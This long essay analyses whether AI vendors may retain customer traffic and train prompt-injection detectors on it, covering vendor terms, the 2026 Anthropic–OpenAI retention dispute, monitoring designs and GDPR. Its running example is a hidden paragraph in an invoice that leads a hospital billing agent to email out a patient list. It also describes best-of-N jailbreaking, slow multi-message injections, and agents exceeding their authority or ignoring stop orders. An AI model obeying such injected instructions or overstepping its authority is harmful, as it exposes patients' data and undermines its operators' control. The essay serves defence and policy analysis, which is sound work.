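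The exception seems to allow a detector for one person's mailbox, as long as it serves the app's approved purpose. Such a detector could learn who normally asks the clerk for balance lists and flag a request from a glove supplier. What it learned couldn't be used to protect other hospitals, or even other clerks at the same hospital.

Slack, the workplace chat service owned by Salesforce, is stricter about storage. It also prohibits developers from using its data "to train an LLM [large language model] under any circumstances" (Slack, 2024). The ban might not cover a small classifier, but trainers often build injection detectors by adapting a language model, and it isn't clear how small that model must be to no longer count as "large". Slack lets developers use data that is both aggregated and anonymized for analytics and development of their app, which might cover counts of injection alerts.

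In May 2025 Slack announced tighter limits on how outside apps store, use and share data. Slack's *API Terms of Service updates* (2025) applied the changes to new apps immediately and to existing ones from June 30. According to the National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025), the new terms ban bulk exports, persistent copies and the use of the data in language models. Glean, which makes software that searches an organization's apps, told customers it could now reach Slack data only one query at a time.

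The ban on use in language models can't be as broad as that summary suggests, because Slack encourages developers to give search results to a model as context. But Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API* prohibits developers from storing or copying anything they retrieve through that interface, or using it for training. This rules out training even a small injection detector on the data. Scanning a message as it passes through should still be allowed, and Slack (2025) added wording on temporary caching to the terms.

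Slack has more freedom to use the same messages. Slack's *Privacy Principles* says that the company's systems analyze customer data to develop models that don't generate text, such as those that recommend channels and emoji, and that data must not leak between workspaces. Slack could perhaps build an injection detector in the same way. But Slack or Gmail can see only the message that contains the injection, while the agent's vendor sees which files the agent opened afterwards and where it sent them. Neither company alone can easily tell that the attack worked.

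### The hospital email by three routes

If the clerk uses a personal account for work, the clerk's own training setting determines whether the hospital's mail can be used for training. One employee using Claude for Chrome, or pasting an invoice into ChatGPT, can therefore make hospital material available for training even if the hospital has refused. A hospital with ChatGPT Enterprise can partly prevent this by blocking people from connecting supported apps to other ChatGPT accounts when the app account uses the hospital's email domain, but apps already connected stay connected.

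On the hospital's business account, the vendor doesn't train on the email by default. OpenAI says in its *App Security Whitepaper* that it continuously monitors for prompt-injection threats and handles app results like any other chat input, under the retention settings the customer chose. The vendor may therefore scan and store the glove invoice.

The hospital could opt in to training, but its consent may not be enough. Anthropic tells connector developers that the terms give Anthropic no right to train on data from their servers. Google's ban on training applies even if the user agrees. The hospital would do better to copy the suspicious email out of the mailbox by hand and give it to the vendor with written permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both treat material someone copied into a chat differently from material their software fetched, even when the text is identical.

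The third route adds a small software firm, which sells the hospital an invoice assistant that reads Gmail through Google's API and sends the text to a vendor's model. The firm is the vendor's customer, so the hospital may have no contract with the vendor. After an attack, the firm's engineers could read the email to investigate and could pass it to the vendor for the same reason. The vendor still couldn't train a shared detector on it, because Google forbids the firm to transfer user data for that purpose.

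The firm might want to publish the attack so that others can learn from it. If the theft counts as unauthorized access to Google data, which is arguable when the agent used its own permissions, the firm has to notify Google before making any public statement. It could then publish a warning, but publishing the email itself would transfer the user's data again.

### Cutting out the attack

Keeping only the sixty words of the white paragraph would help the patients, because their balances don't appear in it, but it might not satisfy the services' rules. Google makes no exception for hostile text in a user's mailbox, and OpenAI's promise about Google data also covers data derived from it.

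Without its surroundings, the paragraph also looks like office procedure, which would badly weaken a detector. Suppose a vendor's customers receive 1,000 emails a month asking them, in nearly the same words, to send a balance list to an audit address, and 10 are attacks. A detector given only the words has to score all 1,000 about the same. At best it learns that each email has a 1% chance of being an attack, so it flags all of them or none, wherever the trainer sets the threshold.

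Now let the detector also see whether the customer has written to that address before. Say the address is new in 9 of the 10 attacks and in 20 of the 990 legitimate requests. The chance of an attack is then

9 / (9 + 20) ≈ 31% for a new address, and

1 / (1 + 970) ≈ 0.1% for a familiar one.

If the detector flags only the new addresses, it catches 9 of the 10 attacks and raises 20 false alarms instead of 990. These numbers are invented, but a detector trained on the sixty words alone could not learn to use the customer's history with an address.

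For adversarial training, the trainer would have to build a mock version of the office in which the agent read the paragraph. This is feasible, and the trainer can partly check the result by running the original agent in the mock office many times. If the attack usually succeeds, the reconstruction has probably kept enough of what mattered. If it doesn't, the trainer may have no way to find out why. For example, the original attack may have succeeded because the hospital's standing instructions told the agent to settle suppliers' payment problems without bothering the finance manager, but those instructions were deleted with the rest of the private material.

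Some attacks are spread across several messages. An attacker could introduce a false audit address in one friendly email and, two weeks later, ask the agent to send "the usual list" to the auditors. Neither message is much of an attack without the other. The vendor's record may already be missing part of an attack, since OpenAI doesn't attach the full file to a conversation when ChatGPT uses information from an app file in an answer.

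The attacks that survive cutting best are the blunt commands that vendors can already collect from the public web.

A vendor could keep a short description along with the sixty words. It might record that the sender was outside the organization, the text was invisible, the agent was paying invoices, the requested action was sending a patient file, and the address was new. This would preserve the clue that mattered most in the example above and identify few people. But someone must choose the fields before knowing which detail the next attack will exploit. The trainer would also need the same description for the 990 legitimate requests, which contain no attack to extract.

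## The 2026 dispute over retaining data from the most capable models

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of prompts and outputs for its most capable models, including for business customers with zero data retention (ZDR). Ten weeks later, OpenAI said it could offer its most advanced models safely without holding customers' data. Thirteen days after that, Anthropic announced an alternative to its retention rule.

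Both companies were mainly worried about people who misuse a model, either as customers or with a customer's stolen login. But the same records would contain attacks on customers, such as the glove invoice, and whoever holds the records can study those attacks.

### Why one request may not be enough

Anthropic had been considering the change for months. According to updates in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals, on March 29 staff sent the company's leaders a report about how different retention policies could improve its safeguards. In May, Anthropic said it had started a major project on retention for "certain future models".

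Two of those models came out on June 9. Claude Mythos 5 was available only to approved partners. Claude Fable 5 was generally available and used the same underlying model with extra safeguards, especially for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists both, along with the 5.1 versions added on August 31 and the 5.2 versions added on November 9.

Most customers noticed no difference, because Anthropic already stored their traffic. A customer with zero data retention (ZDR) could turn on retention in one workspace, use Fable there, and keep ZDR everywhere else. Requests to Fable from a workspace without retention returned an error. The rule also applied on other companies' clouds, although on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform the retained data stays with the cloud provider.

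Anthropic's reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

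With p = 0.5% and n = 500, that is about 92%. A filter that scores each request separately rates each of the 500 questions as only slightly odd, but anyone who compares them can see that they are near-copies.

Weak evidence also adds up across requests. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and an attacker is twice as likely as an honest customer to send a certain kind of question. After one such question, the odds that the account belongs to an attacker are about 2 in 100,000. After 20 in a row, if each were independent evidence, the odds would have grown about a millionfold (2²⁰), to roughly 10 to 1. Real requests aren't independent, and a legitimate security researcher might also send 20 such questions, so an investigator may want to read them.

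Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at the advisory firm Greyhound Research, said in a Chinese trade-press article, CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), that a system can't detect behavior over time unless it stores something. It doesn't always have to store the text. For the calculation above, a running total of the classifier results that Anthropic keeps even under ordinary ZDR would be enough, although Anthropic couldn't recheck old traffic with a better classifier.

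By default, no Anthropic staff can open the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for instance after an automated system flags possible harm, and a log the reviewers can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

A reviewer probably wouldn't have read the glove invoice under this system, because a reviewer would see it only if a classifier built to find harmful use had flagged a billing agent for sending a list to an auditor.

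### Objections from banks, hospitals and law firms

Many customers with ZDR, particularly in regulated industries, said they found it hard to use models that came with retention. Most public information about their objections comes from Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the September 1 announcement of the alternative. Anthropic says it worked with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Anthropic had a commercial interest in presenting the talks as a success, but the objections it reports are specific.

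One difficulty was paperwork. A company that lets another firm store sensitive data may have to notify all of its own customers and update their contracts. The other firm also has to meet the company's internal rules for storing and auditing such data.

Another concern was who reads flagged material. Some companies hold privileged legal documents, financial information that isn't yet public, or drug safety reports, and strict rules govern who may see them. These customers agreed that a human reviewer helps confirm real misuse and clear false alarms, but they wanted the reviewer to be one of their own employees, already trained and cleared for the work.

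Customers mostly didn't object to monitoring itself. They had long monitored their own staff for insider threats and wanted help monitoring agents too, though they asked whether Anthropic's automated systems would meet their regulators' standards. A hospital might want its billing agent monitored but be unable to let a vendor keep its patient list.

OpenAI appealed to these customers on August 19. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) noted that some recent models came with retention requirements that conflicted with many organizations' security obligations or promises to the people they serve. OpenAI didn't name Anthropic, but Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) made the comparison directly.

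OpenAI agreed with Anthropic about the problem. It said its existing ZDR safeguards judged each interaction separately, but the most serious risks often emerge only from several interactions together. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes a set of requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. Both companies wanted a system to examine a longer stretch of traffic, but they disagreed about whether the vendor had to hold it.

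### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, adds a second layer of review to ZDR. If the hospital used it, a request would go through these steps:

1. The billing agent sends the request to OpenAI's model, and the existing automated filters check it by itself.
2. The content stays in storage that the hospital controls. The hospital has to set up this storage and meet OpenAI's technical requirements first.
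3. OpenAI's automated systems examine related requests together and look for patterns of misuse.
4. If they find one, the hospital gets the full alert. OpenAI gets a safety signal with the category and severity but no content.
5. OpenAI uses the signal to decide whether it needs to act against the account. The hospital can investigate with its own records, and can share some of them with OpenAI if it wants to appeal or help with an investigation.

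In August, OpenAI was also developing a version for content stored on its own servers. The customer would control the encryption keys, and OpenAI's staff would have no copy.

Private Retention, formerly called Eyes Off, also uses Private Safety Processing. It keeps content in encrypted logs that people don't read unless the law requires it. As of November 23, OpenAI's documentation didn't state who holds the encryption keys, and referred readers to an appendix of the company's technical white paper for more detail. If only the customer had the keys, OpenAI would presumably need the customer's help to carry out a legally required review.

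OpenAI can impose either Safety Retention or Private Retention on a customer by giving written notice. The documentation limits Safety Retention to cases of severe risk but sets no such limit on Private Retention.

Under Private Retention, OpenAI may keep "flagged content and a sample of requests" from its main interface for building agents. The sample could help with injection defense if it includes harmless traffic, such as ordinary invoices. An automated system could run a new detector on the sample and count how often it raises an alarm. But if nobody may read the invoices that the detector flags, OpenAI would need another automated system to decide which alarms were false, and that system might make the same mistakes as the detector.

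### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic's alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), is similar. Anthropic's automated systems check a "rolling window" of a customer's traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen or leaked credentials and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. The customer can keep this traffic in its own account at Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Alerts go directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them.

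Customers choose separately whether to store the data themselves, manage the encryption keys, and have fully automated review. Anthropic says the customer's cloud provider records every operation Anthropic performs with a customer-managed key. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storing and transferring the data. Customers also have to handle the alerts, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm's security team now has to staff the alert queue.

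As The Stack reports, customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but they control where and how. CX Today's headline, "Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1", overstates the change.

Until EFS was ready, Anthropic offered eligible customers ordinary ZDR on Fable for their own internal business applications, giving up the 30-day record it had insisted on in June. Its real-time classifiers still scan this traffic, and it can withdraw the offer, including for misuse. Anthropic may have judged that established companies were unlikely to run best-of-N attacks themselves, though some of the misuse it had described involved credentials stolen from such companies.

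The two systems seem to differ in what the vendor gets back. OpenAI says it receives a category and severity. Anthropic's announcement mentions alerts to the customer but no matching signal to Anthropic.

It is also unclear whether the exception that lets Anthropic keep flagged sessions for up to two years applies to EFS. As of December 4, Anthropic's documentation applies the exception to "ZDR or HIPAA arrangements" and calls one of its arrangements "EFS ZDR". If the exception covers EFS, Anthropic could keep some of the conversations that customers wanted to review themselves.

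### Private Inference

The safeguards described so far control stored data. OpenAI's Private Inference is meant to protect data while the model is working on it.

OpenAI introduced the framework behind Private Inference at its DevDay event on September 29, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026). On November 25, chief executive Sam Altman announced a test with a small group of customers. *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes the product as an early "alpha" with no published price. Private Inference is one of two parts of a business package called Private Intelligence; the other is ZDR with Private Safety Processing.

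*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains the technique behind it, confidential computing. The customer's software encrypts a prompt and sends it to a protected machine at the provider, where only the code running inside can read it. The machine's hardware signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies this code. The customer's software can check the certificate before sending anything, and an auditor can compare the certificate with published fingerprints of the code.

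An injection detector could run inside the protected machine and scan the glove invoice before the model read it. But if the detector missed the attack, OpenAI's staff couldn't open the invoice afterwards to find out why.

### What customers could use in December 2026

| Arrangement | Availability | Where content is stored | Who may read flagged content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | In force since June 9 | With Anthropic, or with the cloud provider on Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform | Approved Anthropic reviewers, for data Anthropic holds |
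| Interim ZDR on Fable | Eligible customers, for internal use and a limited time | Nowhere by default | Nobody by default |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Rolling out in phases, by application | In the customer's cloud account, if it chooses | The customer's staff, if it chooses fully automated review |
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Listed among OpenAI's API controls, for approved customers | In storage the customer controls | The customer's staff |
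| Private Retention | OpenAI can apply it to specific customers after written notice | In encrypted logs at OpenAI | Nobody at OpenAI, unless the law requires it |
| Private Inference | Alpha test with a small group | Depends on the retention arrangement | Depends on the retention arrangement |

Anthropic now lists EFS as one of the arrangements it offers for its API. To apply, companies fill in a form on Anthropic's sign-up page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, so that Anthropic can check whether they are eligible. Anthropic warns that applying doesn't guarantee access.

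EFS has gaps that particularly affect agents. Anthropic's hosted agents don't run under it. The feature that connects a model to outside tools from Anthropic's side does run under EFS, but its data isn't covered and follows Anthropic's standard retention policy. If the hospital used that feature to reach its mailbox, Anthropic could keep the tool output containing the white paragraph even though the hospital had signed up for EFS. The hospital could avoid this by running the mailbox tool on its own computers and sending the results to the model in ordinary requests.

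OpenAI's agents function, which ordinary ZDR doesn't cover, is ineligible for Private Retention too.

### Would these systems notice an attack on a customer?

Neither company presented its system as a defense against prompt injection. Anthropic's announcement concerns fraud, cyberattacks, stolen credentials and agents that act destructively. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after someone tells it to stop, and says that longer context helps keep agents within "their intended authority". In these announcements, neither company proposes training injection detectors on the stored records. Anthropic says it didn't introduce retention to train on business data, and repeats its promise not to train on that data without permission.

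Some injections could still set off an alert. Emailing a patient list to a stranger exceeded the billing agent's authority to match invoices and draft payments. A system that monitors for such violations might flag the email, though it would have to infer what the clerk wanted from the conversation and the hospital's standing instructions.

A longer record would help most against attacks that unfold slowly. In the two-message attack described earlier, a filter that checks only the request for "the usual list" might not flag it, but a system with 30 days of traffic could connect that request to the first email.

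Anthropic's argument for monitoring across requests applies less well to prompt injections sent to many customers. Someone attempting a best-of-N jailbreak usually has to send all the variations to the model from accounts they control. Someone attempting prompt injection can instead send one email to each of 500 hospitals. Each hospital's records then contain a single odd message, and only someone who can compare records across hospitals can see the pattern.

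Keeping each hospital's record in its own storage under its own keys makes that comparison harder. Anthropic and OpenAI both mention detecting patterns across accounts, but neither describes comparing different customers' content in its announcement. OpenAI could compare safety signals, which might show a rise in alerts across hospitals but not that the emails had the same wording.

### What the vendor learns and what the hospital learns

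Suppose the system catches the glove attack and OpenAI receives a label such as "data theft, high severity". With 16 categories and four levels of severity, there would be 64 possible labels, so each could carry at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits. The white paragraph's sixty words carry about 300 bits, by a common rough estimate of one bit per letter of English. Even if there were thousands of possible labels, one label would carry too little information for OpenAI to reconstruct the paragraph.

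The label might also mislead OpenAI about who was at fault. "Data theft" applies whether a clerk was dishonest, a criminal used the clerk's password, or an honest clerk's agent obeyed a hidden instruction. OpenAI uses the signal to decide on enforcement, so a hospital whose patient list had just been stolen might also find its account restricted. A separate category for "agent followed instructions from outside content" would reduce this risk. It would also let OpenAI measure how often its models follow injected instructions in real use, without revealing any customer's text.

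The hospital can learn much more from the full record. Its staff can open the invoice, find the white paragraph, and see that the agent read it just before searching for the patient list. They can check whether the audit address belongs to a real auditor, which would help them determine whether the paragraph was an attack, something a vendor's trainer doesn't know. They can also search the record for the same sender or wording, work out which patients' data was sent outside the hospital, and block the address.

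However, the hospital has few attacks to learn from. If 1,000 customers each confirmed two injections a year, together they would have 2,000 labeled attacks, enough to be useful for testing a detector and perhaps for training one. But each customer would have only two, and the vendor would have none unless customers sent them in.

The appeals process could provide a few examples of attacks. A hospital whose account OpenAI had restricted would have a good reason to share the email that led to the restriction, and OpenAI could ask during the appeal for permission to train on it. These would again be attacks that its systems had already detected.

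### Who should investigate an alert?

Investigators who work for a vendor have good reasons to want the content. They see many customers, so they may recognize a technique that a hospital's security team is encountering for the first time. They can find attacks that don't fit any existing category. They can also act when the customer is the problem. If alerts went only to the customer, a spy agency using a front company would receive the warnings about its own activity. Checking customers' eligibility reduces this risk but limits who can have the private arrangement.

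Anthropic may eventually need fewer human readers. According to its roadmap, it aims to build, by January 1, 2027, a system that investigates attacks with "minimal or no human involvement", starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. The system would still need access to the content, but perhaps customers could let it work inside their own storage.

The benefits of a shared investigation may not matter to a customer that has no right to share the material. A law firm can't waive its client's privilege just because a vendor has capable investigators. A hospital that promised patients it would share their records only with certain companies has to keep that promise or change it. These customers might instead stay on older models, where Anthropic's rule left the existing terms in place. Older models may resist injection less well, so a retention rule meant to improve safety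 could leave some of the most sensitive mailboxes with weaker protection.

Alerts might be a reasonable compromise. Gogia points out that security teams have worked with derived indicators for a generation, and says the companies differ over custody: Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. The person best placed to tell whether a login was stolen usually works for the customer, so an alert to that person is probably more useful for stopping an attack in progress than a copy of the traffic held by the vendor.

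Alerts are much less adequate for building defenses because they leave out the material needed for training. Under both private systems, the customer has the best version of that material. Neither company has described a routine way for customers to send confirmed injections back for training, although their contracts would allow it with permission. Adding one could be fairly easy. For example, a hospital employee who had just confirmed an attack could click a button, remove the patient data and send the rest.

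Gogia also says that Private Safety Processing isn't a forensic record for the business and that OpenAI hasn't claimed it is one. In Gogia's view, ZDR shifts the burden of investigation to the customer. A large bank can probably handle that, but a small hospital may have nobody who can recognize an injected agent from its log, and it might discipline a clerk for what the agent did.

### What outsiders can't yet verify

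Gogia considers OpenAI's design feasible and expects verification to be the hard part. A customer can see that the content is in its own storage, but will find it harder to confirm what the vendor's software copies while reading that content, or whether the safety signal contains only a category and a severity.

CX Today advises buyers to ask whether a vendor with "zero retention" keeps logs, metadata or safety signals, whether any human can see the content, who controls the keys, and which countries' authorities can reach the servers. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told CBINEWS that such systems may make it easier for banks and hospitals to adopt AI, but whether they satisfy privacy law depends on how each one is implemented.

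Auditors could use attestation to answer some of these questions. If OpenAI published the code that reviews customer traffic, auditors could check what the code sends back and confirm that the protected machine was running that version. Without the published code, attestation would show only that the machine's program had not changed.

*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that confidential computing offers weaker guarantees than end-to-end encryption because users still have to trust more than the code, including the hardware maker, outside network operators and the abuse-monitoring system. Miller describes a recent test in which a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone using them. Afterwards OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, disconnected three of them, including one that apparently runs only private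 inference on protected hardware. That is a tiny sample, and it doesn't show that the hardware itself failed.

In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists trust boundaries, appeals, incidents and software updates among the open problems with these designs.

Software updates would be especially awkward for injection detectors, because vendors have to retrain them often as attackers adapt, and auditors would have to check each new version. If a vendor published its detector so that anyone could verify it, attackers would also get a copy to practice on. The vendor could instead show the detector only to a few trusted auditors, but then the hospital would have to rely on the auditors' word.

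## European data protection law

If the hospital is in Rotterdam, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, applies to the glove invoice, as does the hospital's contract with the vendor. The GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person, which includes the clerk's name, the colleagues in the mail thread and every line of the patient list. It probably doesn't cover the white paragraph by itself, unless the attacker included someone's name.

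No article of the GDPR mentions prompt injection, so a vendor that wants to train on a hospital's email has to satisfy several general rules at once. The hardest to meet are the rules on following the hospital's instructions and on handling health data.

### Who decides what the email is for

Article 4 distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The hospital chose to have an agent match its invoices, so it is the controller, and the vendor that runs the agent is its processor. Under Article 28, a processor may use the data only on the controller's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires something else.

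Scanning the invoice for injections fits this arrangement. Article 32 requires both controllers and processors to keep personal data secure, so a vendor that runs a detector over incoming mail is doing part of the job the hospital hired it for. Measuring the detector's false-alarm rate on the hospital's own mail probably fits too.

A hospital doesn't need its vendor to train a detector for every customer in order to get its invoices paid, so the vendor does that training for its own purposes. Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that breaks the rules by choosing its own purposes and means counts as a controller for that use. The vendor takes on a controller's duties without gaining permission for the training. It must find its own legal basis, inform the patients and deal with their objections, and it has already broken the rule that a processor acts only on the controller's instructions.

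The hospital should be able to instruct the vendor to train a detector that serves only that hospital, and the vendor would remain a processor. With a shared detector, the vendor would choose the design and decide which other customers benefit, so a regulator would probably treat the vendor as a controller, alone or jointly with the hospital, whatever the instruction said.

One enforcement case shows how much detail regulators expect. In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 had broken the law. The Commission's license agreement didn't specify clearly enough which personal data Microsoft would collect and why, and its instructions to Microsoft weren't clear enough either. The EDPS closed the case in July 2025, after the Commission had specified the data and purposes and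 tightened the contract so that Microsoft acted only on documented instructions, except to meet certain legal duties. The EDPS applied a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation's rules on processors closely match the GDPR's.

The EDPS held the customer responsible for the vague contract, though the case wasn't about training AI. So if a vendor trained on patient mail under a broad security clause, a regulator could pursue the hospital as well as the vendor. The security wording in Anthropic's addendum, for example, doesn't specify which of a hospital's emails would go into a training set or how long they would stay there.

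### From paying invoices to training a detector

Under the purpose limitation rule in Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, an organization that collects data for one purpose may not reuse it for an incompatible one. Article 6(4) lists five factors for judging compatibility. Some support reusing the glove invoice and others weigh against it.

The purposes are fairly closely linked, since the hospital needs secure billing and the detector would make billing agents more secure. The context counts against reuse, because patients gave their details to the hospital in confidence and have never dealt with the vendor. So does the nature of the data, some of which concerns health. The possible consequences depend on what the vendor trains, since a detector that returns a score is less likely to reveal a patient's balance than a model that writes text. Safeguards such as encryption or replacing names with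 codes count in favor of reuse.

The white paragraph would probably pass this test, and the patient list would probably fail. The ordinary invoices are harder to judge. They hold less sensitive data than the list, but nobody used them in an attack, so their link to security is weaker.

France's regulator, the CNIL, published guidance in 2022 on processors that want to reuse customers' data. The controller has to apply the compatibility test to the particular reuse and give written permission, and the people whose data is reused have to be told about it. The processor then becomes a controller for the reuse and is responsible for its own compliance. The CNIL thought that improving a cloud service could pass the test with safeguards such as anonymization, but that marketing would have more difficulty. Improving an injection detector looks much more like improving a cloud service than like marketing,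 but the decision to allow the reuse still belongs to the controller, such as a hospital.

The GDPR treats further use of personal data for statistical purposes as compatible with the original purpose if the organization has suitable safeguards. A vendor that counted injection alerts across its European customers could rely on this rule more easily than one that copied the emails, though it would still have to resolve its role as a processor.

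### Security as a legitimate interest

A controller also needs one of six legal bases for using personal data. Consent is impractical here because the vendor would have to ask everyone whose name appears in the mailbox. The most plausible basis is Article 6(1)(f), which allows processing that is necessary for a legitimate interest unless the interests or rights of the people concerned override it.

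Recital 49, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, names network and information security as a legitimate interest. It describes security as a system's ability to resist malicious actions that compromise stored or transmitted personal data, and it mentions providers of security technologies. A prompt injection that emails out a patient list fits that description well. But the recital covers only processing that is "strictly necessary and proportionate", and a recital can't create an exception that the articles lack.

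The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national regulators sit together, applied the test to AI in EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Regulators should check three conditions:

1. The interest is lawful, clearly stated and real. The opinion's examples include building an AI system to detect fraud and "improving threat detection in an information system".
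2. The processing is necessary. It must serve the interest, and no less intrusive way of serving it may exist.
3. The interests and rights of the people in the data don't override the interest.

A vendor would meet the first condition easily. It could also cite other hospitals' interests, since Article 6(1)(f) covers the interests of third parties.

The main difficulty is showing that training on customers' personal data is necessary. The EDPB considers personal data unnecessary if the controller can achieve its purpose with a model that doesn't involve any. OpenAI and Google already train defenses on attacks they write themselves, so a regulator would ask why those aren't enough. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), released for consultation in July, similarly lists considering synthetic data among the measures a company could take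 before it collects personal data from the web for training.

EU sources differ on how well the alternative has to work. EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), the regulators' general guidance on this legal basis, uses the test of whether other means would reasonably work "just as effectively" in its final version, adopted on November 10. A footnote in the 2024 opinion quotes a stricter view from an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, who wrote in a 2008 case about a government register that the alternative only has to perform adequately.

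Suppose a detector trained on manufactured attacks misses 5 of every 100 real injections, and one also trained on customers' mail misses 3. Under the "just as effectively" wording, the vendor can reasonably claim that the mail was necessary, unless better manufactured data would close the gap. Under the stricter wording, the detector that misses 5 might be adequate. As manufactured attacks improve, using real ones becomes harder to justify in Europe.

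The vendor would also need evidence of that gap before it started training on real mail, but the obvious way to get the evidence is to do that training. It could avoid this circularity by running the comparison with a few customers who had agreed to take part, using mail that contains no health data. If the real mail made no difference, the vendor would have no case for training on it.

Some strong arguments in the balancing step favor patients. The EDPB considers whether people could reasonably expect their data to be used this way, and says that a mention in a privacy policy isn't enough to create that expectation. It also considers whether they have any link with the controller and whether the data reveals private matters such as finances. A patient who owes the hospital €900 has no link with the vendor and wouldn't expect it to keep a record of the debt.

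But the same opinion lets regulators count benefits to the people concerned. Patients benefit if billing agents stop sending their records to strangers. A detector trained on one hospital's mail mostly protects patients at other hospitals, though, and a regulator might give that benefit less weight when assessing the risk to the patients whose data the vendor used.

The vendor can improve its position by adopting safeguards that the EDPB suggests, such as replacing names and email addresses with fake ones, offering people an unconditional right to opt out, and waiting some time after collection before training on the data. The delay would reduce the value of attack data, because attackers change their methods. The opt-out would do little for patients who don't know that the vendor has their data. Substituting fake names seems the most useful of the three, provided that the trainer preserves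 the relationships between the people and organizations named, because a supplier's request for patient balances is just as odd when the supplier's name has been changed.

Regulators also worry about security tools themselves. A&O Shearman's *The European Data Protection Board publishes draft guidelines on legitimate interest*, a law firm's summary of the 2024 draft, reports a warning that some security products analyze the content of communications on a large scale, which can weigh heavily in the balancing test. The final version still has a section on network and information security. The Belgian lawyer Wery (2026) argues in *Intérêt légitime et RGPD* that the Board has softened its position on legitimate interests, but that some ambiguities remain.

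Public authorities can't rely on legitimate interests when they carry out their official tasks, so a public hospital would need another legal basis for giving the vendor its mail as training data.

### Health data

Article 9 forbids the use of health data and other special categories unless one of a fixed list of exceptions applies. The patient list probably counts as health data, because it shows who received care at the hospital and may show what they were treated for. The exceptions don't include legitimate interests or network security.

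The hospital can normally rely on an exception for providing care and managing health services. That exception also covers the vendor while it works on the hospital's instructions, but not once the vendor starts training for its own purposes. The vendor would then need its own exception, most obviously the explicit consent of each patient.

The EDPB quotes a 2023 Court of Justice judgment against Meta on data sets that mix sensitive and ordinary items. If an organization collects such a set in bulk and can't separate the items at the time of collection, the prohibition on processing sensitive data covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. If a vendor copied the complete record of the invoice session, the prohibition would therefore cover all of it, including the white paragraph.

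The vendor could reduce the problem by using software to extract the white paragraph from the session before anything enters a training set, or the hospital could extract it and send only that paragraph. The law therefore encourages extraction that removes much of what a detector needs to learn. A short description of the circumstances, such as whether the address was new, would restore some of the context without including anyone's health data.

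A smaller issue is that labeling a named sender as an attacker may fall under Article 10 of the GDPR, which restricts the use of data about criminal offenses. The named sender may also be innocent, since attackers can forge addresses. Developers can avoid both problems by deleting the sender's identity and recording only whether the customer had dealt with that address before.

### Taking out the names

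If a hospital replaces every name in an email with a code and keeps the key, the email may or may not still be personal data when a vendor receives it. The Court of Justice answered a similar question in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025.

The Court of Justice of the EU's *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025) traces the dispute to the 2017 resolution of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It asked them for comments, replaced their names with codes, and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which didn't have the key to the codes. The SRB hadn't told the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte would receive their comments.

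The court held that the comments related to the people who wrote them because they expressed personal opinions. But Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data* explains that whether coded data is personal data for a recipient depends on the circumstances, including whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people in it. The case concerned the regulation for EU institutions, but the GDPR has the same definition of personal data, according to Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

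A coded email could therefore be personal data for the hospital but not for the vendor that receives it, provided the vendor cannot identify anyone from it. If the vendor still has the original in a 30-day log, it could find the names by matching the two texts. Under zero data retention, the vendor might have nothing to match, so a customer's refusal to let the vendor store its traffic could make a coded sample easier to share later.

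Replacing names with codes also leaves identifying details in the rest of an email. A message about "the mayor's hip operation" identifies the patient without a name, and a supplier's bank details may identify a sole trader. Whoever prepares the sample has to read the text for such details or use software that can detect them.

The hospital would still have to tell patients that the vendor receives their data, even though the vendor sees only codes. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) reports that the court judged this duty from the controller's viewpoint at the time of collection. The duty applies here because the hospital can identify its patients.

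### The detector after training

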